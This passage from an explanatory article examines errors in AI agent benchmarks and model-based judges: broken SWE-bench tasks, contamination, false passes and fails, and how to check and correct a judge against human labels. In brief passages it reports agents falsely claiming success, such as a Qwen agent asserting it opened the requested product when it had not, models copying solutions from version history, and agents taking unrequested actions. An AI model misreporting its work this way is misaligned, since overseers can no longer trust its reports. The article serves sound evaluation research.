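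The unaudited tasks probably have different faults. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests can't be rejecting most correct solutions. But loose tests make a task easier to pass, so an audit of tasks that a model often fails will tend to miss them. The strengthened tests in SWE-ABS exposed wrong patches on about half of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's audit is therefore good evidence of false fails on difficult tasks but little evidence about false passes.

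Choosing which tasks to audit from one agent's failures can also bias the corrected ranking in that agent's favour. Suppose agents A and B each pass 70 of 100 tasks. Reviewers examine only the 30 tasks that A failed, find 10 of them broken and remove them. A now has 70 of 90 (78%). If B passed 4 of the removed tasks, it now has 66 of 90 (73%). Nobody has examined the tasks that only B failed. Anyone who corrects a leaderboard by removing broken tasks should select the tasks to audit from the failures of all the agents.

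### Contamination

A benchmark is *contaminated* for a model if the model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. Contamination is hard to avoid with SWE-bench, because the projects, their fixes and their release notes are public, and AI companies train models on public code.

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

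OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recall the benchmark. Each reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact change that developers had made to Django's login code. Claude quoted word for word a comment from the original code of the astronomy library Astropy, and Gemini reproduced both the description and the fix for a task about usernames. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material in training. It doesn't show how far contamination raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected.

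Contamination does more damage when the tests are too specific. The Pylint tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that an agent can't work out even from a perfect understanding of the problem but can reproduce if its model has memorized the original fix. Such a task can reverse the ranking of two agents by rewarding the one with more exposure to the benchmark.

Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, rejects the argument that public data makes a benchmark invalid. Press (2026) points out that scores were close to zero at first, so models had not simply memorised the answers. This is a good reply to the claim that publishing a solution is enough to make models succeed, but a weaker defence of recent scores, since newer models may have memorised solutions that earlier ones did not.

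### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. To reduce the risk of contamination, Scale AI chose public projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its code under the same terms. The best score on the 731 public tasks nevertheless rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

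An automatic filter first read the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and looked for common reasons why models had failed. They did this several times for each task before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own judgement before looking at the filter's analysis.

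| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 286 flagged | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Engineers | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% covers all 731 tasks, so it is comparable to the 16% figure for SWE-bench Verified, not the 59.4% one. The estimate for Pro likewise counts the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, since neither review looked at them. If OpenAI had mixed some of those tasks in with the flagged ones, it could have estimated how many faults the filter missed and how readily the engineers call an ordinary task broken.

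OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** require a particular implementation, like the Pylint tests.
- **Underspecified descriptions** leave out something that the tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Misleading descriptions** point agents towards the wrong behaviour. In a task from the OpenLibrary project, which The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes, the instructions asked for one space where the test expected two.
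- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, while the other faults mostly cause false fails. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage, which engineers found in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69) and the agent-assisted review found in 4.1% (about 30). Low coverage may be harder to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad patch passes.

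OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and did not name a replacement. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because tests from real projects usually check for one particular fix rather than accept every valid solution.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells coding agents and one of them had done badly on this benchmark. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. When the firm replaced SWE-bench Pro in June, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI published its audit as it released a new model,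 GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a reason to check the audit, but the faults are still real. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark for its own reason, which was that some models had copied the solution from a project's version history. Anyone can also confirm that a test imports a function that the description doesn't name. The totals are harder to confirm because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task for either benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticises this omission and calls for published audit trails.

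Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro V2 in September. According to Morph, a vendor of coding tools, it has 642 validated public tasks, only 89 fewer than the first version. OpenAI had judged at least 200 of the original tasks broken, so Scale AI may have repaired some of them or considered them sound.

### False fails in computer-use benchmarks

A *computer-use agent* operates websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing, much as a person would. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that the scorers of five benchmarks for these agents had marked as failures. For the four web benchmarks, they shuffled each agent's failed runs and took runs from the agents in turn, so that no agent dominated the sample. For the fifth, OSWorld, they took an equal number of runs from each of three agents and spread the runs across different applications.

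Two language models from different companies labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run the models disagreed on and 30 they agreed on. Majority vote settled the remaining disagreements.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
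| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The causes differed between benchmarks. WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, while OSWorld's end-state checks missed valid alternative solutions. On AssistantBench, which uses live websites, agents ran into broken search engines and pages that required visitors to prove they were human. One OSWorld task required agents to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

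The samples are too small to compare individual benchmarks closely. None of the 24 WorkArena runs had a wrong verdict, but the true error rate there could still be above 10%. The overall figure also depends on how many runs came from each benchmark, so it is not the error rate for all failed runs on the five benchmarks.

Whether a failure verdict was wrong is partly a matter of judgement. The two human groups reviewed the same 104 runs, and one judged 20.2% of the verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%. These runs included every disagreement between the models, so people would probably agree more often on a random sample. The result also depends on the evidence available. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one language model found 8 cases of rejected correct work instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. An evaluator who stores only text logs may miss around 40% of such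 errors.

If 15.3% of an agent's recorded failures should have been passes, correcting them adds 9.2 points to a score of 40% and 3.1 points to a score of 80%. The corrected scores would still not be true success rates, because Dong and colleagues did not review any passed runs.

### Maintainers' review of patches that passed

The best evidence on passed runs comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers asked whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified are good enough for real projects. They recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 patches by five models on 95 tasks; 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

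The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

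After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and those are false passes under almost any definition. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These are false passes only if the task is to produce a patch that the project can use, rather than just to fix a bug.

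Ranking agents by how many of their patches are usable, rather than how many pass the tests, could change the order. Maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches from GPT-5 and 60 from Claude Opus 4, so the tests hardly separated the two models. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than Anthropic's models, and a ranking by usable patches would take that into account.

In METR's audit, the tests rejected 31 patches across 27 tasks, and a maintainer would have accepted a rejected patch on only one of those tasks (3.7%). OpenAI found faults in most of the tasks it audited, but the two audits used different samples and standards. OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed and asked whether the tests were fair. METR counted a false fail only if a maintainer would accept the patch, so a patch that worked but was untidy didn't count. Because METR's rate is based on only 27 tasks,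 its 95% interval extends up to 18%.

METR's figures may not apply to current agents, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems, so the result measures how usable the patches were as submitted, not the most the models could do.

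Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Each patch gets a weighted score for correctness and design, but scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%.

### Automated auditors

Language models can now do part of an audit. *AgentSuite* (Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents COBA, a program that uses fixed rules and a language model to look for contradictions between a task's user request, tools and environment, expected answer and scoring rules. In the flight change, for example, a rule could check that the search tool returns the flight in the reference solution, and a language model could check that the customer has a reason to hear the price difference that the scorer looks for.

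Suh and colleagues report that COBA closely matches expert reviewers and finds faults that people have trouble spotting. They also found that faulty tasks can change models' scores.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to 168 benchmarks. Its auditing program reported major faults in 77 of 225 tasks from the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot, 7 of 50 from a benchmark for finance agents and none of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench. These counts depend partly on the program, which may detect faults more easily in code than in customer conversations.

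A program can check every task, which human reviewers rarely have time to do, but people still need to check the program for errors. Suppose it flags 60 of 300 tasks. Reviewers take 30 flagged and 40 unflagged tasks at random, without knowing which are which, and find faults in 27 of the flagged and 2 of the unflagged. That suggests 54 faulty tasks among the 60 flagged and 12 among the remaining 240. If the reviewers had checked only flagged tasks, they would have missed those 12.

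## Checking a model-based judge against human labels

When a language model judges which runs pass, the evaluator needs to know how often the model is wrong and whether it is wrong more often for some agents than others. To find out, the evaluator has people label a sample of the runs without seeing the model's verdicts, then compares their labels with those verdicts.

### Labelling a sample of runs

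The sample of runs should cover every agent and every kind of task, and include both runs the judge passed and runs it failed. At least two people label each run independently, without knowing which agent produced it. They then discuss the runs they disagree on, or a third person decides.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), researchers used part of this procedure on a small scale to check three judges that look for things agents did without being asked, such as editing files while answering a question. For each judge, one person labelled ten runs: four the judge had flagged, three it had not, and three borderline cases. The person answered "can't tell" for two runs, which the researchers left out of the comparison. As in audits of suspicious tasks, the raw agreement rate in such a sample is not the rate for all runs, because the sample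 deliberately includes many borderline ones.

When the judge and a human labeller disagree, the labeller is sometimes wrong. The labeller in that study ignored some edits that seemed unimportant, although the written definition covered any edit, and the researchers concluded that the judge had been right. That is a fair reading of the definition, but with only one labeller they couldn't tell how often other people would misread it.

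The judge then grades the same runs, using the same model version, prompt and inputs as in the ranking. If the evaluator rewrites the prompt after seeing the labels, the next check needs newly labelled runs, because the revised prompt may be tailored to the original runs.

The last step is to compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels for each agent separately, as well as overall. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, found that a judge agreed with programmed checks on 90.5% of runs by one agent and 95.9% of runs by another. Detecting such differences requires many human labels. If the judge passes 75% of an agent's successful runs, an estimate of that share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points when the sample contains 20 successful runs, and 5 points when it contains 75.

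### Statistics from one table of counts

Suppose people label 100 runs, and the judge grades the same runs.

| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Judge: fail | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Six statistics are common:

- *Accuracy* is the share of runs on which judge and people agree: (45 + 35)/100 = 80%.
- *Precision* is the share of the judge's passes that are real successes: 45/50 = 90%.
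- *Recall* is the share of real successes that the judge passes: 45/60 = 75%.
- *F1* combines precision and recall: 2 × 0.90 × 0.75/(0.90 + 0.75) = 0.82.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of real failures that the judge rejects, which is 35/40: (75% + 87.5%)/2 ≈ 81%.
- *Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce.

For kappa, imagine that the judge passed the same number of runs but picked them at random. It would agree with people on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of runs, so

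$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. F1 has no fixed value that marks chance agreement. If human labellers passed 60 of 100 runs, a judge that passed all 100 would have a kappa of 0 but an F1 of 0.75.

### Agreement when nearly all runs fail

Accuracy is misleading when almost all runs have the same outcome. If agents succeed on only 5% of tasks, a judge that marks every run as a failure is 95% accurate, but its kappa is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%. The same problem occurs when nearly all runs succeed and the judge marks every run as a success.

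If the judge from the table grades 800 runs, of which 40 are successes, with the same error rates, it passes 30 of the successes and 95 of the failures. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, but its kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.31 and its precision from 90% to 24%. Recall and balanced accuracy stay the same. Precision therefore depends on how good the agents are as well as on the judge, so evaluators should be careful about comparing it between a strong agent and a weak one.

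*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect. It reports results for the Universal Verifier, a judge of web agents, on two sets of runs. Accuracy was higher on the second set (88%, compared with 81% on the first), but kappa was lower (0.58, compared with 0.64). The reported error rates imply that nearly 60% of the runs in the first set were successes, compared with about 17% in the second.

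Kappa can also look better when an evaluator combines groups with different success rates. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that search code for security holes, compared a judge based on Claude Opus 5 with the majority label from three people on 600 items. The two matched on 92.7% of items, compared with 50.6% expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.85. But the items came in six groups of 100, and the kappas calculated from the published counts for each group range from 0.76 to 0.86, with an average of 0.82. The combined figure is higher than most of these because it also includes agreement about which groups have more positive items. The same can happen when an evaluator combines results from strong and weak agents.

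### Disagreement between people

People often disagree about whether an agent succeeded, which limits how well their labels can measure a judge's accuracy. If two people agree on 88.4% of runs and make independent mistakes at the same rate, each mislabels about 6% of runs. A perfect judge would then agree with either of them on only about 94% of runs. Discussing disagreements improves the final labels, but it can't correct mistakes that both people made.

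People can miss failures when they label runs. In Rosset and colleagues' second set, two people labelled each of 106 runs and disagreed about the outcome of 22 (kappa 0.57). After seeing the judge's verdicts and reasons, the labellers changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, nearly always from success to failure. One labeller had given credit to an agent that found a list of neighbourhood maps but never returned it to the user.

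Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, comparing its kappa of 0.58 with values of 0.53 to 0.57 between people. But they report that the judge's kappa with people was 0.39 before people saw its reasoning and 0.63 afterwards. Some of the increase comes from people correcting real oversights, and some may come from people deferring to a confident explanation. Only the labels people gave before seeing the reasoning are independent of the judge, and these support the conclusion less strongly.

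Experts can also apply different standards. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents. Where two experts labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 runs labelled as successes and considered 8 (27%) of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot and chose one with a mobile screenshot. The 30 runs were not a random sample of the dataset, so 27% is not its error rate. Still, differences of a percentage point or two between judges tested on such labels mean little.

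### MobileJudgeBench

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, built MobileJudgeBench to test judges of agents that operate Android phones. They took 289 tasks from six benchmarks, covering 59 apps, and ran up to four agents on each, producing 931 runs. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four on each. They watched a video of the run and could inspect every screenshot, action and piece of the agent's reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels and settled the rest by discussion. In the final labels, 492 runs (52.8%) were successes, so accuracy is not misleading here in the way described above.

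The researchers combined six judge methods with five language models to make 30 judges. Five of the methods come from existing benchmarks, and the sixth is a simple baseline of their own. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Evidence | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidArena | Actions and screen elements as text | 87.7 | 88.2 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
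| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its elements | 83.8 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.1 |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against subgoals | 83.7 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked | 89.8 | 90.6 | 84.7 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, its elements, summary of steps | 89.3 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Simple baseline | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 90.9 | 90.8 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 84.9 |

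Judge accuracy ranges from 76.4% to 90.9% and depends on the combination of method and model. The SPA-Bench method is nearly the most accurate with GPT-5-mini and nearly the least accurate with Qwen. An evaluator therefore has to check the exact combination that will do the grading against human labels.

The simple baseline did as well as the more elaborate methods. In 25 comparisons with other methods on the same model, it was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it scored 0.1 points higher than SPA-Bench (95% interval −1.8 to 1.9) and processed 3,500 tokens (pieces of text or image) per run, compared with SPA-Bench's 21,900. Over three repeats on 100 runs, its verdict changed on 6 with GPT-5-mini and 4 with Gemini.

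### Which statistic predicts a correct order

Wang and colleagues then asked which of these statistics best predicts whether a judge will put agents in the right order. They calculated the agents' success rates from the human labels and from each judge's verdicts, and used the rank correlation between the two to score how well each judge reproduced the human order. They then correlated that score with each statistic across the 30 judges. They did the same for the average error in the success rates.

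| Statistic | Correlation with correct order | 95% interval | Correlation with error in success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.66 to 0.92 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.66 to 0.92 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | 0.65 to 0.91 | −0.79 |
| Recall | 0.74 | 0.43 to 0.85 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.23 to 0.30 | −0.22 |

Precision did not predict how well a judge reproduced the human order of the agents. A3 with essential states on GPT-5-mini had a precision of 92%, and AndroidArena on Claude had 91%. Both achieved this by being strict, and both rejected about a third of the real successes. But A3's order had a correlation of 0.90 with the human order, and AndroidArena's had only 0.69. As with programmed scorers, the order depends on whether the errors fall evenly on the agents, which precision doesn't measure.

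False passes can still do harm. High precision often came with low recall among these judges, and a judge with high precision and high recall would rank agents well. The results also don't favour F1 over accuracy, since 0.90 and 0.89 are practically the same. The three best statistics tend to rise and fall together when about half the runs succeed, but they could differ more on a benchmark where few runs succeed.

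A judge can also rank agents in nearly the same order as human labels do and still get their scores badly wrong. The SPA-Bench judge, run on Qwen, passed 98% of the successes but also many failures. Its ranking correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking, but its success rates were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues report that the choice of judge moves agents by up to 13 places. Their ranking has 24 entries because it counts each of the four agents separately on each of the six benchmarks. It therefore compares agents on easy benchmarks with agents on hard ones, and a judge gets credit for distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. If each agent appeared only once, none could move more than three places. Some entries also rest on only about 20 runs, so one verdict changes their success rate by about five percentage points.

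The researchers measured both the judges' quality and the accuracy of their rankings on the same 931 runs. Any peculiarity of those runs affects both measurements, so the correlations might be lower on new data. In a further test that used separate data, Wang and colleagues picked the most accurate judge on five benchmarks and tried it on the sixth, where it ranked between first and ninth of 30 and was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge. Choosing a judge from labelled data thus works reasonably well on another phone benchmark, but the test doesn't show that the correlations would hold on new data.

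### Screenshots and opposite errors

More screenshots made the judges more accurate. The simple baseline reached 83.8% on GPT-5-mini with only the final screenshot and 90.8% with up to 48. The other three models tested gained between about 2 and 6 points. The final screen often doesn't show what happened earlier. In one run, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges marked the run as a failure.

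Accuracy also depends on screenshot resolution. It fell to 86.7% when the researchers allowed up to 192 screenshots but shrank them to keep the total number of pixels the same. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so almost all of the loss must come from the smaller images. Adding a list of the elements on the screen made little consistent difference.

Two of the models made opposite mistakes. For each, the researchers collected the runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong.

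| Judge model | Runs wrong | Successes rejected | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78 | 7 | 71 |

GPT-5-mini often relied too much on the last screenshot or didn't recognise an unusual form of success. Qwen overlooked conditions in the task. An agent asked to find the nearest parking lot opened one of the search results, and the judges passed it without checking the distance.

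But a model's strictness can change with the judging method. GPT-5-mini was strict with a different method but lenient with the simple baseline, where its recall was 95% and its precision 88%. This means that it wrongly accepted failures more often than it wrongly rejected successes.

The same judge's results show why an evaluator should look at each agent separately. The judge accepted 37.5% of the failed runs by the agent that used GPT-5-mini, but only 10.7% of the failed runs by other agents. Part of the gap arises because that agent's failures were also harder for judges on other models to spot. After allowing for this, the extra leniency was 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 21. It hardly affected the ranking, since the agent failed only 56 times. Across all six methods, GPT-5-mini showed no clear leniency towards its own agent, and Qwen was stricter with its own.

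### Web agents and AgentRewardBench

On web tasks, Lù and colleagues found that model-based judges were too lenient and rule-based scorers were too strict. They tested 12 judges on runs from five benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The benchmarks' own rule-based scorers had a higher precision, 83.8%, but rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful (a recall of 55.9%).

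Scorers missed 44% of the successful runs in AgentRewardBench, but only about 27% of all runs were successes, so the missed successes make up about 14% of the runs they marked as failures. This is close to the result from Dong and colleagues, who found that 15.3% of failure verdicts were wrong on a similar set of benchmarks.

The errors also changed the order of the agents. The table shows success rates in per cent over all five benchmarks.

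| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0 | 38.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 35.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3 | 31.7 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 13.3 |

The rule-based scorers put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, although experts put it nine points behind. The judge kept the experts' order overall but reduced that gap to 3.6 points, and on WebArena and WorkArena++ taken separately it also placed Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. (Llama's figure leaves out the one benchmark that requires images.)

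Many of the false passes occurred because the judge treated the agent's statements as true. In one run, the Qwen agent was asked to open the product in the second row and second column, but it opened one in the first row and stated that it was in the right place. The judge, which had no screenshot, repeated the claim and passed the run.

### Side effects and repeated actions

The experts in AgentRewardBench also marked whether an agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating actions. Judges detected repetition well, but the results depended on the model. The GPT-4o judge found 97% of the repetitive runs, and 80% of its warnings were correct. GPT-4o mini with a screenshot found only 18.5% of the repetitive runs.

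The judges were nearly useless for detecting side effects. The GPT-4o judge flagged 92% of the runs that had side effects, but it also flagged more than three quarters of all runs, and only 7.7% of its flags were correct. About 6.5% of all runs had side effects, so flagging runs at random would have been almost as precise. The highest F1 of any judge was 0.21, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A ranking of agents by the side effects these judges flagged would mostly reflect false alarms.

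Newer judges handle side effects in a separate step. The Universal Verifier first scores the task, then checks the run again for actions nobody requested, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart. This is sensible because criteria written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do. However, people labelled the runs in that study only for process and outcome, so the results don't show how many side effects the extra step catches.

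### WebJudge and newer judges of web agents

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled every run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also built a judge called WebJudge. It uses a language model to list the task's key requirements, rate each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and then decide from the relevant screenshots and the list of actions whether the agent met the requirements. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because agents often falsely claim success.

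With OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs on average.

| Agent | Success rate, people | Success rate, WebJudge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 82.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 30.0 | 85.3 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 26.0 | 89.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 87.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 27.0 | 86.3 |

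The top three agents ranked the same under WebJudge as under human labels. Agent-E rose from sixth to fourth, but the human labels put the last four agents within 2.7 points of each other, too close to separate on 300 tasks. The more serious change is that Operator's lead over Claude 3.7 grew from 5 points to 11. The figures imply that WebJudge rejected about 40 of the 169 tasks that people judged Claude 3.7 to have completed, and about 29 of Operator's 184.

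High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate score. WebJudge agreed with people more often about Browser Use than about SeeAct, but its score for Browser Use was further off. It made about 44 mistakes on SeeAct's runs, 21 in one direction and 23 in the other, so they almost cancelled out. It made only 32 on Browser Use's runs, but 22 of these were successful runs that it marked as failures, so the score was too low. Evaluators therefore need to publish how many errors of each kind the judge made for each agent. They also need these figures to correct the scores.

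Longer runs are harder to judge. On Operator's runs, which could exceed 100 screenshots, two older judges agreed with people less as the number of steps rose. One used only the last screenshot, and the other received so many that it failed to pick out the relevant ones. WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high up to 80 steps.

Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on AgentRewardBench. The o4-mini version had higher precision than a GPT-4o version (82.0% compared with 73.7%), but it rejected so many successes that the success rates it estimated were off by 10.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the GPT-4o version. The GPT-4o version was therefore better for comparing agents, although developers who train agents on the runs a judge accepts have good reason to want high precision.

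A judge that works well on websites may not work well elsewhere. Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, on runs by three of their agents, and it agreed with people on 87.0% of runs overall. Its accuracy on the phone tasks in MobileJudgeBench was 76.3%, slightly below that of all 30 judges.

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues released in 2026, accepts fewer failed runs than WebJudge. It writes its criteria before seeing the run, so they don't adapt to what the agent did, and picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. On the second of its two test sets, it accepted 8% of failed runs, compared with 40% for WebJudge with o4-mini and 26% for WebJudge with GPT-5.2, the model the verifier uses. The newer model therefore accounts for part of the improvement.

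The verifier also rejected about 31% of the real successes. Every human-labelled run came from one agent, Fara-7B, so the study can't show whether the verifier is equally accurate for different agents. The verifier's 1% false-pass rate on the first test set is less informative because the developers used that set to improve its design.

### Judges that inspect the environment

Some recent judges are agents that can search the web, query a database or operate a program. Such a judge can check an agent's claim to have changed a spreadsheet by opening the file instead of relying on the record of the run.

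In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 516 runs of 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software. For all but the web research tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment to restore the final state, then let the judge explore it. They compared two models with and without tools, using F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Judge model | Without tools | With tools |
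|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools added about 13 points for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. The gains were largest on presentations, at 31 points for GPT-5-mini and 25 for DeepSeek, and smallest on databases, at 2 and 6 points respectively. A written record of clicks reveals little about the resulting slide, whereas a database command already describes the change it makes.

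Shi and colleagues state that judges with tools consistently outperform the best judges without them, but their results don't fully support this. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. They didn't test Gemini 3 Pro with tools, so it is unclear how much the strongest models would gain. F1 also makes the judges look better than they are, because a judge that passed everything would score 67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

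Giving the judge more turns to explore raised its score, but more reasoning did not always help. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. DeepSeek did about equally well with and without extended reasoning.

The approach depends on restoring the state the agent left behind. Shi and colleagues excluded office tasks whose final state changed when they repeated the same actions. A live website may also change before the judge visits it. An evaluator who controls the environment can instead save a copy at the end of each run. The judge should work on that copy, because its tools could alter evidence that a human reviewer may need later.

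## Ranking agents with a judge that makes mistakes

A judge can agree with people on most runs and still put the wrong agent first. The error formula for programmed scorers also applies to judges. If $p$ is an agent's true success rate, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ its false-pass rate (the share of failures it passes), the observed pass rate is

$$s = pr + (1-p)f.$$

In the example below, the judge recognises both agents' successes equally well but accepts more of B's failures.

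| Agent | True success rate | Recall | False-pass rate | Passes from successes | Passes from failures | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 54% | 4% | 58% |
| B | 55% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 49.5% | 11.25% | 60.75% |

B leads by 2.75 points in the judge's scores, although A is really 5 points better. B moves ahead once the judge passes more than about 19% of B's failures. In MobileJudgeBench, one judge's false-pass rates differed between agents even more than in this example.

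If the false-pass rate were 0.10 for both agents, B would score 54% and A would stay first, but the gap would shrink from 5 points to 4 because it is multiplied by $r-f = 0.8$.

### Recovering the true success rates

Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{s-f}{r-f}.$$

For A this is (0.58 − 0.10)/0.80 = 60%, and for B it is (0.6075 − 0.25)/0.65 = 55%. Epidemiologists have long used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model-based judges.

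The evaluator needs separate error rates for each agent. If the evaluator instead pools equal numbers of failures from A and B and finds a false-pass rate of 0.175, the corrected scores are 55.9% for A and 59.7% for B, and B's false lead grows from 2.75 points to 3.8. Correcting both scores with the same error rates cannot fix a wrong order, because the formula subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number.

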